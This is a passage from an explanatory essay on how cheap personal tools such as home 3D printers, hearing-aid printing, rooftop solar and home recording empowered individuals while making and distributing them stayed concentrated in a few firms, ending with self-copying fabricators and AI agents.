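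The large makers also control many of those sales. All five own clinics in the United States, and an audiologist told The Capitol Forum that these clinics pay much less for hearing aids than independent ones do. Some hearing aids are "locked", so only the manufacturer or an affiliated clinic can repair them. In November 2026 the Italian chain Amplifon, reportedly the world's largest hearing-aid retailer, completed its purchase of GN's hearing business, according to Teleborsa's *Amplifon completa l'acquisizione di GN Hearing* (2026). There are still five large makers after the purchase, but another of them is now joined to a chain of shops.

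American regulators tried to increase competition in 2022 by allowing companies to sell some hearing aids without a prescription. By 2025 only 5.7 per cent of people who reported hearing problems had bought one of these, though 70 per cent of first-time buyers were choosing them. Four of the five large makers launched their own brands, and Sony left the market in 2026. The newcomer that has put the most pressure on prices seems to be Apple, which is much larger than the established makers and whose earphones can now work as hearing aids.

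The printing industry that grew up around hearing aids is concentrated too. In 2001 two Danish graduate students built a prototype scanner for hearing-aid shells, and they later founded 3Shape. Freund and colleagues report that the company now controls 90 per cent of the market for the scanners and software. The two students outdid established firms by building a dominant company.

### What people expected of home 3D printers

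Cheap home 3D printers became practical partly because the main patent on the usual method, which builds an object from layers of melted plastic, expired in 2009. MakerBot, a Brooklyn company, began selling printers that year, based on the RepRap project's published designs.

Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, predicted in *Makers* (2012) that desktop machines would open up manufacturing much as the web had opened up publishing. *The Economist* announced a third industrial revolution the same year. In early 2013 President Obama said 3D printing could change the way people make almost everything.

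MakerBot's own history was less revolutionary. In 2012 it stopped publishing the full designs of its newest printer. The next year Stratasys, the established company that had owned the patent, bought MakerBot for about $400 million in shares. In 2016 MakerBot outsourced production to a large contract manufacturer.

The research firm Gartner forecast in 2014 that companies would ship 2.3 million 3D printers in 2018. Companies sold about 600,000 desktop printers that year. But the research firm CONTEXT estimated that companies shipped more than a million printers costing under $2,500 in the first three months of 2025 alone. Chinese companies made about 95 per cent of them. Four of the best-known, Creality, Bambu Lab, Anycubic and Elegoo, are based in Shenzhen.

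Small firms can still succeed in this market. Bambu Lab didn't exist before 2020, and within a few years it was one of the leading printer makers. But like 3Shape, it grew into a large company, and it succeeded because it made a better printer, which its customers can't make for themselves.

### What home printers save, and what people print

In a 2013 study, the engineer Joshua Pearce and his colleagues examined whether a home 3D printer was worth buying. They chose 20 household items with free designs, such as phone cases and a shower head. Printing all 20 took about 25 hours and $18 of plastic and electricity. Buying them would have cost between about $300 and $2,000, depending on the versions chosen. A printer then cost about $575, so a household that printed only these items each year would recover that cost in four months to two years.

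In 2017 Emily Petersen and Pearce tested whether a beginner could do the same. Petersen printed 26 items, about one a week for six months. They estimated that over five years she would save about twice the money spent on the printer if she would otherwise have bought the cheapest versions of the items, and about ten times if she would have bought expensive ones.

These studies show that a home printer can be a good investment, but they probably overstate what a typical owner saves. Petersen and Pearce counted the full price of each item as a saving, although people often print things they would never have bought. They also did not count the owner's time as a cost. If each of the 20 items took an hour to choose, set up and clean, and the owner's time was worth $15 an hour, that would cancel out the lower estimate of savings.

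The average American household spent about $51,000 in 2013. By these estimates, printing would have saved it between 0.6 and 4 per cent of that, which is useful but not enough to live on.

Popular designs on file-sharing sites include toys, ornaments, storage boxes, brackets and improvements to the printer itself. A home printer is probably most valuable for making replacement parts, because a broken plastic clip can otherwise make a $300 appliance useless. Few owners print most of what they use. Freund and colleagues point out that printing doesn't beat conventional manufacturing for making simple items in bulk, and most household goods need metal, cloth or electronics as well as plastic.

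Home printers have been more useful to people starting small businesses. Suppose someone buys 20 printers at $300 each to make toys. They can sell a new design every week, while an injection mould for one toy might cost more than the $6,000 they spent on printers. Many such businesses exist, and some pay independent designers a monthly fee for permission to sell prints of their work. If a toy becomes very popular, though, a company with a mould can make it for much less.

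Larger firms can use small printers too. Prusa Research, a Czech company that grew out of the RepRap project, uses several hundred of its own printers in a factory to make plastic parts for new ones. This is the closest thing in commercial use to Bowyer's self-copying printers.

### When the tool is personal but its maker is not

In all these cases, ordinary people or small firms got a tool they once could not afford, while a few companies came to dominate making or renting it. Forman and Goldfarb found that newcomers filing patents in information technology had become more geographically concentrated, though this is not direct evidence about the size of their companies.

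Concentration among toolmakers doesn't always give them power over the people who use the tools. Rooftop solar is an example. China has more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every main stage of panel production, but Chinese companies compete so hard that panel prices collapsed and many of the companies lost money in 2024. Around a third of Australian homes now have rooftop panels, which produce roughly an eighth of the country's electricity.

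Households with solar panels have taken real business away from power companies, which is more than home 3D printers have done to any large manufacturer. Unlike a printer, a panel makes one product that every home uses, needs no feedstock, and works for decades with almost no attention. Most owners still buy electricity at night, so they supply only part of their own needs, and none produces anywhere near as much as a power company.

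Publishing is a weaker counterexample. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that for decades, people with a printer on their desk still went to a shop when they wanted a book. E-books removed most of the cost of making and delivering a copy, and authors in the United States now self-publish more than two million titles a year. Some of these authors outsell those with large publishers. In 2022 the novelist Brandon Sanderson raised $41 million from readers for four books he published through his own company. But he had become famous through a traditional publisher, and most self-published authors depend on Amazon to reach readers.

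Billie Eilish and her brother recorded her first album largely in his bedroom, and it won the Grammy for album of the year in 2020. They had matched the best studios in the world with inexpensive equipment. But a label owned by Universal, the largest record company, released the album, and three companies still receive roughly two thirds of the world's income from recorded music.

Individuals have had their clearest success against corporations in video. In June 2024 Jimmy Donaldson, who calls himself MrBeast, overtook the Indian record company T-Series to have the most subscribers on YouTube. He had started as a teenager filming himself at home, but by 2024 he had several hundred employees and was no longer competing as an individual. YouTube also decides which videos to recommend and keeps 45 per cent of the advertising income from most of them.

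These successes usually come through somebody else's shop or network, and the most successful individuals hire people. This fits Hanson's list of costs that remain when production becomes cheap. Once everyone can make a song or a video, it is hard to get anyone to notice yours.

### Tools that cannot copy themselves or replace their users

An unlocked home fabricator that can copy itself could break this pattern, because its owner would not need a manufacturer to get a second one. Computers, printers and solar panels could not copy themselves, so anyone who wanted another had to go back to a manufacturer.

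Software gives some idea of what might happen to manufacturers if people could copy their products, since people have always been able to copy software. In 1976 Bill Gates complained in an open letter that fewer than 10 per cent of the owners of an early home computer had paid for Microsoft's programming language, although most were using it. Microsoft still became one of the most powerful companies in the world. It sold its later software mainly to computer manufacturers, who couldn't easily avoid paying, and customers kept choosing it because other programs required it.

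That precedent favours large companies, but it isn't a close match for personal fabrication. Microsoft could collect its money from manufacturers because people couldn't copy the computer as well as the software. With a self-copying fabricator, people could copy both, and there would be no factory where a company could charge for them.

The other difference is that these tools left most of the work to their users, who still had to write the novel or think of the video. As Donaldson's channel grew, he needed writers, editors, set builders and people to negotiate with sponsors, which only an organisation could supply. AI agents can already do parts of those jobs. If they become able to do nearly all of them, the next person to overtake a record company might not need to hire anyone, but the record company wouldn't need its employees either.
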